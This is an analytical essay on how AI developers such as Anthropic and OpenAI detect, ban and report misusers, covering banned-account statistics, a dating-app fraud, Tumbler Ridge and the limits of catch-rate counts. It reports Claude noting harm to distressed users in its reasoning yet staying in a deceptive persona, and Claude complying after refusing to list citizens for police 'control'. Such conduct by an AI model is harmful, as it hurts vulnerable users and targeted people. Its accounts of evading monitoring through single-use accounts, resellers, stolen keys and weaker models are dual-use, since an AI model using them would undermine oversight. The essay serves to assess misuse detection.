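Human investigators mostly combine clues that are weak on their own. The staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, but repeatedly named their institutions, locations and jobs in conversation. Their documents carried official footers, and Anthropic could check some of the names against public sources. OpenAI had several clues about one of the Chinese-origin groups in its June 2026 report: Simplified Chinese prompts, VPN use, vocabulary typical of the public security system, and a user's description of his accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. It still could not identify the operators' institution.

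The more of an operation passes through the model, the more evidence the developer can combine. OpenAI saw this in a fraudulent hiring scheme that resembled known North Korean schemes. The participants used ChatGPT for everything from writing CVs to answering interview questions. Nimmo and colleagues judged that using AI at every step had made the scheme more efficient but had also "increased their exposure".

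Investigators can also search for a particular danger. Anthropic found at least four of its six weapons cases, including the Yemeni rocket cell, through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. This is stronger evidence for the optimistic reading than propaganda bans are, because the rocket cell had deliberately hidden what its software was for. AI developers could search for signs of catastrophic misuse in the same way. But the weapons cases involved long engineering projects, and someone who asked only a handful of questions would leave far less evidence.

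### What 832 banned accounts looked like

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides statistics on a large group of misusers rather than a few chosen stories, which is rare in this field. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators both contributed to finding them. The 832 are a subset of the accounts Anthropic investigated and banned in that period, limited to those with enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques. The matching produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

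Each account then received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that somebody who built working malware but had no known victim would still score above zero. Their score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves, not the probability that an attack would succeed.

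Most of these people were preparing attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that 560 of the 832 used AI to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique.

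Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Because skill was part of the score, Guru and colleagues removed it and compared it with the remainder. The correlation was weak (r = 0.28), with differences in skill accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a person used was no better a guide (r = 0.27). It also made no difference whether people used the chat window, the programming agent or a direct software connection.

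GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk actors. It stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little supervision. Guru and colleagues concluded that the riskiest actors "are not always the loudest or the most prolific" and often appear ordinary in the type and volume of techniques they use. Anthropic has since been developing ways to detect this chaining of attack stages.

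"Ordinary" here means ordinary compared with other banned attackers. The study contains no legitimate users, so it cannot show whether a dangerous hacker looks like a normal customer. It does suggest that a developer who ranked suspects by how many techniques they used, or how skilled they seemed, would often put the wrong people at the top of the list.

Anyone Anthropic banned after three requests would probably have left too little detail for the researchers to use, so misusers who made few requests may be missing from the study even where the company caught them. The weak correlation with skill may also partly reflect who got caught, and the study can't rule this out. If the most skilled attackers are also the most careful, some of the most dangerous would have escaped, and the skilled people left in the sample would be the careless ones.

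The best-known result is that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the study period to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain some of the rise. The scoring also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so improving a classifier could change the scores even if users behaved as before.

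Some evidence suggests that behaviour changed as well. The use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 per cent between the two halves, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. A general improvement in detection would not obviously raise one and lower the other. But Anthropic could have improved mainly at noticing what hackers do after a break-in, which could produce the same pattern, so the cause of the rise remains uncertain.

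### A fraud that no single message revealed

The dating-app network that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 shows how little a single conversation can reveal. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles a user saw were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for additional messages with in-app coins. The studio hired real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince suspicious users.

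Claude received instructions like those of an ordinary role-play or companionship app. Such apps are common, and their users know that they are talking to software. This case differed in its advertising, payments and hired humans, none of which appeared in the conversations. Anthropic found that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", but it also reports that in a few sampled conversations, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning and still replied in character.

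A better message filter might have stopped some of those replies, but it could hardly have blocked the rest without also blocking legitimate companion apps. The scale of the business was much easier to notice. The personas sent or received about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or at most about 94 for each person they talked to. Most of the accounts also belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which Anthropic often disrupts through its general checks for account abuse, though it does not say how it first found this studio.

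This kind of fraud is only profitable if it reaches many people, so the operators could not have avoided sending so many messages. Someone seeking technical help for an attack might also send messages that each look harmless, but would have no commercial reason to send millions of them.

### What the developer cannot see well

Under zero data retention, the AI developer does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers. A classifier can in principle still block a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot review earlier conversations when something later looks suspicious. The platform for life scientists used such a service to hide the content of its users' requests. Anthropic seems to have learned a good deal about the platform only because its developers also used Claude through accounts without zero data retention.

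Resellers cause a different problem because their accounts don't correspond to individual users. Anthropic found one relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it to produce a complete grant application in about an hour. A developer monitoring for heavy or repetitive use would notice the relay, but could miss an individual customer whose very light use was hidden in its traffic.

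Sometimes users do not know which model they are using. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One of these customers, who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a targeted individual. Anthropic could read the request, but the account that sent it had been set up to serve Moonshot, so banning it would not identify the customer or stop them from using Kimi.

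Thieves get similar cover from stolen API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use a model at the company's expense. To the developer, a thief's activity initially looks like that of a legitimate customer. The French-speaking activist who broke into political organisations ran his campaign on stolen keys for a month, and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. One data-theft gang used a single victim's key for about three weeks.

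Misusers can also divide their work over many sessions, as the Yemeni rocket cell and the other weapons developers in Anthropic's report did. Some also divide it between AI models, so each company sees only part of it. The Chinese researcher who wrote software for suppressing air defences had another model running on his own internal network. AI developers cannot see what people do with models on their own machines.

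Exploiting these gaps does not require the resources of a state. The activist was one person, and fraudulent resellers advertise access at a discount. A careful amateur could buy from a reseller simply because it was cheaper, and be hidden without trying to be.

### How long operations ran

The reports seldom give the date when a misuser first used the model, so the time to detection is usually a guess. Clubic's *Des messages anti-IA générés avec ChatGPT*, a French news article, gives approximate dates for the Chinese-origin campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026. For other operations, the best available start date is often that of a public trace, such as the registration of a website. The table gives rough limits on the time to detection, based on such dates and on the period each report covers.

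| Operation | First dated sign | Cut off | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine marketing company's political comments | Facebook accounts probably created, mid-December 2024 | By June 2025 | Up to about six months | Nimmo and colleagues |
| Fake Israeli think tank, the Burke Institute | Website registered, February 2025 | 25 August 2026 | 18 months | Tom's Hardware |
| French agency's 70 news sites | Websites registered, mid-2025 | December 2025 or later | About five months or more | Anthropic |
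| Iranian articles under false bylines | First articles, July 2025 | Ban announced 8 October 2026 | 15 months | CNA |
| Chinese-origin campaigns on data centres and tariffs | Late 2025 | Activity ends early 2026 | A few months | Clubic |
| French-speaking activist's break-ins | Spring 2026 | Not given | One month on stolen keys | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election-manipulation platform | Fake news site registered, 10 May 2026 | By August 2026 | Under four months | Anthropic |
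| Russian drone-swarm software | Work begins, mid-May 2026 | By August 2026 | Under four months | Anthropic |

Some of these delay figures are probably too high. The Burke Institute's website may have existed long before its operators used ChatGPT to promote it, and OpenAI could not have detected them before then. The table is also biased towards shorter delays, because it cannot include operations that nobody has noticed yet, and those may have the longest delays.

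Even so, detection normally seems to take months. That delay is tolerable for a propaganda campaign with few readers, but far too long for data theft. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters went from first access at one software company to stealing its data in bulk within hours. At another victim, according to Anthropic, they used a single stolen credential to gain full administrative control of the cloud systems in about three hours. Detecting them within a week would have been faster than in most of the cases in the table, but still too late for those victims.

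### Overt intent and skilled actors

In discussing biology, Anthropic remarks that overt malicious intent often suggests an actor is "not all that sophisticated". More sophisticated actors can present their requests as legitimate research, and only the wider context reveals their intent. In some cases the user may not know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic science or defensive.

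If the remark is right, filters that look for stated intent will mostly stop less capable people. Stopping them is still worthwhile, because an incompetent person who openly asks for help with a mass killing is dangerous if the model can make up for his incompetence. Anthropic designed its earlier biological safeguards mainly with novices in mind. Still, a long list of people blocked after stating their plans would reveal little about people who conceal their intent.

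Skilled actors also get caught, which is the main reason not to read the reports as a record of only incompetent ones. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) covers accounts that OpenAI linked to APT5 and APT15, two Chinese state hacking groups. Much of what the account holders asked for was routine technical help, such as configuring systems and fixing scripts. GTG-1002 and the hotel Wi-Fi spies are other examples of trained professionals who were detected.

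The same article describes a more careful Russian-speaking malware developer, whose campaign OpenAI named ScopeCreep. The developer registered accounts with temporary email addresses, used each for a single conversation to make one small improvement to the program, then abandoned it and opened another. OpenAI still found the accounts, which is probably the best published evidence that spreading work across many accounts does not always defeat detection. The Hacker News does not explain how OpenAI linked them, but the developer kept returning with the same software, and each new account gave OpenAI another chance to notice it.

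Employees of a sophisticated state institution can still be careless, as the Iranian propagandists were when they named their own workplaces. Catching such employees is therefore weak evidence that developers would catch a cautious person working alone.

The reports include a few light users. In one of Anthropic's Chinese cases, a police academy student used a single prompt to have Claude name ten private citizens for the authorities to "control" and sort them into enforcement categories. Claude had refused an earlier request from the student but then complied. This is close to the quiet misuse that a sceptic would expect the reports to miss, because it involved very little activity but could have had terrible consequences for the people named. However, Anthropic also found links between the student and a municipal cyber police unit that used Claude to produce daily surveillance reports,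 and it banned them as part of the same cluster.

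## What happens after detection: bans, return and referral to police

A developer that detects misuse can ban the user's accounts, share what it has learned with other companies and governments, or report the user to the police. Usually it only bans the accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) states that most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

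OpenAI's automated tools flag accounts and conversations that may break its rules. Trained staff then review the flagged messages in context, including the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for closer review. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

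### Banned users who come back

A ban immediately cuts off the model's help, which matters most when someone is halfway through a project. It does not take back anything the model has already produced. The Yemeni rocket cell still had its offline simulation toolkit, and Mali's interception system kept running. A banned user can also try again under another name.

The largest known return after a ban was commercial. Operators affiliated with Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning, which they wanted for training the company's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the other. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in the campaign between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

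Anthropic does not give the volume just before and just after the ban, so readers cannot tell how much the ban slowed the copying. The operators lost thousands of accounts that had taken some effort to create, but they evidently had others. Some of the surviving accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies that train AI models, which suggests that the accounts belonged to a proxy service with several customers. As long as such services can keep opening accounts, a customer who loses access can buy it again.

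Besides banning accounts, Anthropic has built classifiers that recognise the copying itself. Unlike a ban, a classifier can block the same kind of request from an account that Anthropic has never seen. However, the requests must share something distinctive. Alibaba's requests did, because the operators attached to each one a fixed prompt telling Claude to write out its reasoning.

OpenAI has repeat offenders too, including the Stop News operators. The developer of the ScopeCreep malware abandoned each account after one use, so losing any one of them would have barely hindered the work. The unauthorised platform for life scientists regained access to Claude within days.

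Each return gives investigators another chance to recognise an operation, but someone planning a single attack may need to get back in only once.

### Moving to another model

A ban by one company does not apply at another. The operators of the Kenyan campaign, for example, used both ChatGPT and Claude.

Some misusers rely on several models from the start. In the dating-app fraud, Claude wrote the personas' side of the conversations. A smaller model from another developer suggested replies for the hired humans to send and scored the attractiveness of users' faces, while an image-editing model produced pictures for the fake profiles. When Anthropic banned the studio, it removed the most important part of this system, but the studio still had the rest and could look for another chatbot to replace Claude.

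Good safeguards can also push people to other models without a ban. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model. Anthropic reports that they chose these models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

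This is good evidence that Fable's safeguards worked. But it also shows that a determined user will look for the weakest model that is still good enough, which may come from the same developer. Anthropic's protection against such a user therefore depends partly on how well it guards its older models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are a harder problem. Nobody can ban their users, and the original developer normally has no conversations to share with other companies or report to the police.

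Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos classes. If today's open-weight models lag by even a full year, they would be roughly as capable as the Claude model that GTG-1002 used for espionage in 2025, and a similar group could now do much of the same work without an account for a developer to ban.

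Distillation may shorten the lag further. Anthropic argues that a model trained on Claude's answers can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the companies doing the copying. Its related warning that safeguards don't carry over to the copy is easier to accept, because classifiers and account bans operate outside the model.

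### What sharing information adds

Other companies can sometimes act against parts of an operation that a ban doesn't affect. Anthropic could close the studio's Claude accounts, but only the app stores could remove its dating apps. The apps behaved differently while a store was reviewing them, and the studio varied the names in their code so that stores would not link the more than 20 versions. Anthropic told Apple and Google how this worked and which publisher identities the studio had used. It also told the other AI developers how the studio was using their models. Anthropic doesn't report what the recipients did with the information.

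Sharing information between companies works best when an operation has something other companies can recognise, such as a web address, a piece of malware or a set of linked accounts. For a person working alone, the useful information would be a name, an email address and perhaps the conversation itself. Sharing these with rival companies would be far more intrusive, especially if the first company had banned the person by mistake or for something minor.

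Unlike companies, governments can make arrests and impose sanctions, but some misusers work for governments. There would have been no point in reporting the Chinese official who used ChatGPT as a diary, or the consultant behind Mali's interception system, to the local police. In such cases a developer may be able to do little more than ban the accounts, publish what it found and warn the people targeted.

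### Tumbler Ridge

Referral to the police is the only one of these responses that aims to stop the person rather than cut off their access to a model. The best-known decision not to refer someone concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar, who at 18 carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, cited a Wall Street Journal report that her messages included references to gun violence and that employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

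Some employees reportedly disagreed. Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived gunshot wounds to the head and neck, said 12 employees had wanted to contact the authorities, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). Edmonds is suing the company, and no court has yet tested the families' claims.

On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

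O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, on 26 February. She said OpenAI had made its criteria for referring accounts to police more flexible, because a user may be close to violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases. She said OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria.

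O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence. The thresholds matter because reviewers can only refer cases to police if those cases reach them.

It is unclear when OpenAI's changes to the criteria took effect. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working on them with experts "several months ago", but Global News reported that OpenAI had not answered when asked for the exact date. If they took effect before the shooting, Van Rootselaar's old account already met OpenAI's threshold for referral and nobody had gone back to check it.

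In March, Solomon asked for such a check. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted the company to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Such a review could identify dangerous people whom OpenAI had banned under the old rules. It would also show how many more referrals the new rules produce.

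OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for the failure to notify police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient". By then victims' families were preparing to sue in California. Their lawyers chose California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and because British Columbia's law often gives no compensation to the relatives of a child who has been unlawfully killed.

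In September, 30 students, teachers and other witnesses sued OpenAI, adding to seven lawsuits from victims' families (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

The province itself sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September, alleging negligence, a defective product, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the province's central claim, that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The case centres on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). If the province wins, developers would have a strong financial reason to refer more people to the police.

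The claim about the telephone call is plausible but hard to assess. Police would have had eight months to act, but what they could do would have depended on what was in the messages and what they already knew about her. OpenAI has refused to show the province the conversations.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also sought information about the messages. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the commissioner's office asked OpenAI for the information in February, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation also covers ChatGPT's replies, including whether they could have influenced the user's behaviour. Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether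 the reviewers applied a bad rule correctly or missed an obvious warning.

British Columbia's attorney general has asked Canada's federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, has argued that restricting access to chatbots would still not specify what a company must do once its systems detect alarming behaviour.

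The Tumbler Ridge shooting complicates the argument over whom developers can detect. Van Rootselaar was the sort of lone amateur a sceptic would expect them to miss, but an automated system flagged her eight months before she killed anyone. The response failed, yet OpenAI could have counted its June 2025 ban as a successful enforcement action until the day of the shooting.

### What the referrals have achieved

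OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

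OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories. One was about a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer denies guilt, and a court case could eventually show whether he was preparing an attack. The authorities released him on 13 August after holding him for 54 days, so he was arrested in June. OpenAI therefore appears to have referred him before the start of the quarter whose results the case was meant to illustrate.

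News outlets have reported other cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* describes several in the United States. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) covers a later one in South Korea.

| Case | What the user allegedly wrote | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
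| ChatGPT, Florida, March 2026 | He spoke of killing his ex-girlfriend | OpenAI told the FBI; he pleaded guilty to charges including written threats and received eight years' probation | Tom's Hardware |
| ChatGPT, Brazil, 2026 | Plans to kill his son and attack police | 54 days in custody, then release with an electronic tag | Rijo |
| Claude, San Antonio, August 2026 | Questions about shooting at a nearby elementary school | The FBI alerted police, who arrested a 22-year-old man | Tom's Hardware |
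| Claude, San Francisco, August 2026 | A threat to Anthropic's chief executive, and a claim to have bought a rifle | Anthropic told police; no arrest | Tom's Hardware |
| Claude, Florida, September 2026 | A threat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, then a mention of a new gun | Anthropic told police, who arrested her on a felony charge | Tom's Hardware |
| Claude, South Korea, November 2026 | A threat to bomb Anthropic's headquarters | Police found no explosives and were still considering charges | IBTimes UK |

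Some of these referrals may have saved lives, but none of the published accounts proves it, because a person can be guilty of making a threat without intending to carry it out. The mentions of guns in the San Francisco and Florida cases come closest to evidence of preparation, but the San Francisco police made no arrest.

Most of these users also stated their intent, which gave the company something definite to report. Someone who asked only technical questions would be much harder to refer to police, even if a reviewer felt uneasy about them.

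### Attacks by people who used chatbots

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies extremists' use of technology, has a longer list of attacks that went ahead. It has counted more than 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or commit violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026).

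The organisation gave its evidence to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in July 2024. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* describes some of the cases. The perpetrator of a car bombing outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025 allegedly used ChatGPT for planning. In a stabbing by a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025, ChatGPT allegedly supplied a map of the school. In an attack near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, an engineer allegedly used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and misdates the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so some of its details may be wrong.

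It is unclear whether OpenAI flagged any of these three users before the attacks. It is also unclear how much the chatbot helped, since an attacker could find a school map or a video about explosives without one. The 70 people counted were killed in attacks where AI played some part, and many of those attacks might have happened without it.

OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, Brian Fishman, told the inquiry that the number of cases involving ChatGPT was unsurprising because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. That is a fair point, since even a very safe product with hundreds of millions of users will have some murderers among them. But when Tech Against Terrorism tested how chatbots respond to requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, ChatGPT refused only 48 per cent of them, compared with 80 per cent for other models. Popularity cannot explain a lower refusal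 rate, though some of the answers may have withheld the dangerous details without refusing outright.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, citing a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In October, eight American states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had helped users plan violence, including mass shootings, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

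### Whether to report more people

The best argument for referring more users to police is that the developer may be the only one who knows about a threat, so if it doesn't report the user, nobody else might. Police can ask a developer for a user's data, but only if they already know about that user. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists only 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026.

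A referral can also go wrong. The South Korean man wrote his bomb threat on 24 November. Anthropic reportedly contacted the FBI immediately, and the FBI alerted the South Korean police, who searched his flat on 2 December. He told them he had been angry at Claude's answers and was "just swearing at it as a joke". The police decided there was no danger.

This seems to have been a false alarm, and an unpleasant one for the man. The search also came eight days after the message, which would have been long enough for him to act had he been serious. For people outside the United States, referral through the FBI may be too slow for the imminent threats it is supposed to address. The direct contacts that O'Leary promised Canada are a sensible response, and other countries would benefit from them too.

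Many more people write about violence than commit it, so a lower threshold would bring many more false alarms. Novelists and frightened or angry people write things that look bad out of context. The Florida woman called her conversation with Claude a diary. If users think the police may read such conversations, some will stop confiding in chatbots that could direct them to help, and others will move to models that nobody monitors.

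Privacy advocates object to AI companies' role in policing. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Another concern is that companies may give police incomplete records. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer argues that investigators received only his client's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not tell whether the farmer had raised the idea of violence himself or the chatbot had encouraged him.

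Limited police capacity is a weaker objection at present. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that police would be overwhelmed if the company reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's barrister was openly sceptical. Hate speech is also far more common than signs of a planned attack, and OpenAI's 200 referrals in three months would hardly burden a single large police force.

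OpenAI made 126,597 reports about child abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, in the first half of 2026. That is roughly 300 times its quarterly rate of violence referrals. But abuse images are easier to sort than threats because the images are illegal in themselves. In early tests, OpenAI's new image classifier flagged 48 per cent fewer images and still found the same number of abusive ones. A similar improvement would be harder for threats, because the same sentence can be a plan, a joke or a line from a novel.

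Police may also fail to act on the warnings they receive, and more warnings help little if nobody follows them up. The Southport killer had already been referred three times to Prevent, Britain's counter-terrorism programme, and the inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped.

On balance, there is a good case for reporting to the police more of the users whom human reviewers have already banned for violence. An automated filter has flagged these users and a person has read their conversations, so the number of pointless reports should be manageable. The case for sending police every conversation that a classifier flags is much weaker. OpenAI appears to have moved towards reporting more banned users since Tumbler Ridge, but nobody outside the company can say how far without figures from before and after.

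The word "imminent" in OpenAI's threshold is also a problem because it may not cover slow preparations for a mass-casualty attack. It suits a man who says he has bought a gun and names a school, but somebody could spend many months acquiring the means to kill thousands of people without an attack ever seeming close. Anthropic's privacy policy is broader, allowing disclosure when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. The passage quoted by Tom's Hardware doesn't require the harm to be imminent. Under that wording, Anthropic could report someone in the early stages of planning, but whether its staff would do so because of a few suspicious technical questions is much less certain.

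## Why a count of disrupted operations does not give a catch rate

A catch rate is the number of operations caught divided by the number attempted, and the reports give only the number caught. Bans and referrals affect only people whom a developer has already noticed. Judging a defence also requires knowing how many people it failed to notice.

OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 networks, but its catch rate depends on how many networks misusers started. It would have stopped about 80 per cent if they had started 50, but only 1 per cent if they had started 4,000. Nothing OpenAI has published rules out either total. Both percentages are also generous, because they count every disruption as having come before the harm.

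A rising count of disrupted operations doesn't necessarily mean that misuse is rising, because a developer that hires more investigators will find more misuse even if no more is going on. If bans double in a year, misuse could have doubled, or the developer could have doubled its staff and found more of the same amount. A developer that stopped looking would have nothing to report, however much misuse there was. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, builds an index of AI incidents partly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. It lists this problem among the weaknesses of its data, and adds that companies may change what they detect and report over time.

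Complete totals, like selected cases, leave out the misuse a company didn't detect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans and the number of appeals it processes. Appeals can help show how often the company bans legitimate users by mistake, but they provide no information about the misusers it missed, who have no ban to appeal.

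### An invented example with two kinds of misuser

Suppose that 1,000 operations try to misuse a model in one year (all numbers in this example are invented). Of these, 900 are careless and use the model heavily, reuse accounts and write down what they are doing. The other 100 are careful and send few requests, worded like ordinary work. The developer catches 80 per cent of the careless operations and 5 per cent of the careful ones.

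| Kind of operation | Attempts | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 900 | 80% | 720 | 180 |
| Careful | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| All | 1,000 | 72.5% | 725 | 275 |

The developer could truthfully announce 725 disruptions and, if it somehow knew the number of attempts, a catch rate of 72.5 per cent. That rate sounds respectable, but the catch rate for careful operations is only 5 per cent. Careless operations make up 99.3 per cent of the catches, so someone who read all 725 case files would learn a lot about careless misusers and very little about careful ones, who account for a tenth of the attempts and more than a third of the misses.

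The overall rate mostly reflects the larger group. If the developer could no longer catch any careful operations, its total would fall from 725 to 720 and its overall rate from 72.5 to 72 per cent, a change too small to notice when comparing one year's total with the next.

Counting catches of careful operators separately would be an improvement, but it would not give their catch rate, which also depends on how many attempts they made. Five catches would be a rate of 5 per cent if they made 100 attempts and 50 per cent if they made ten.

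Publication adds a second selection effect, because the developer chooses which of the operations it caught to write up. Suppose it publishes the 20 most interesting cases, including all five careful operations and 15 of the careless ones. Careful operations make up a quarter of the published cases, although they were less than 1 per cent of the catches. A reader could easily conclude that the developer is good at catching careful people. If the developer instead left out all five, perhaps to avoid revealing how it had found them, the same reader might conclude that it never catches them.

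Anthropic's published cases went through this second selection, because the company chose them for being notable and novel. Even the study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

Commercial motives also affect which cases companies choose to report. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research firm Forrester, describes the reports as partly marketing, designed to show that a company detected the abuse, intervened, stopped it and added safeguards. Forrester still thinks security teams are wrong to dismiss the reports, because they contain evidence that only AI providers can see. This seems right, since a well-documented case is good evidence that something can happen, even if it is poor evidence of how often it does.

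The misuse described in developers' reports may not be representative of all misuse. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews abuse reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds that threat actors use language models to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks. This is a fair summary of the reports, and Forrester reads them in much the same way. Applying it to threat actors in general requires assuming that people who try something novel are as easy to catch as people who don't. The paper takes its two examples of highly automated attacks in 2026 from other sources. They are a ransomware operation called JadePuffer, which a language model reportedly carried out from start to finish, and a break-in at Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

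### Comparing the two readings with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two hypotheses. The person starts with some odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence under hypothesis A ÷ probability of the evidence under hypothesis B)

Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds where they were.

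Extreme versions of the optimistic and sceptical readings of the reports can serve as the two hypotheses. Under "equal detection", the developer catches 80 per cent of every kind of operation. Under "careless-only detection", it catches 80 per cent of careless operations and no careful ones. Suppose the developer reports 720 catches without describing them. How much this count favours either hypothesis depends on what the reader knows about the number of attempts.

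A reader who knows that there were 900 careless operations and 100 careful ones would expect about 800 catches under equal detection and about 720 under careless-only detection. If operations are caught independently of one another, a count of exactly 720 favours careless-only detection by about a hundred million to one.

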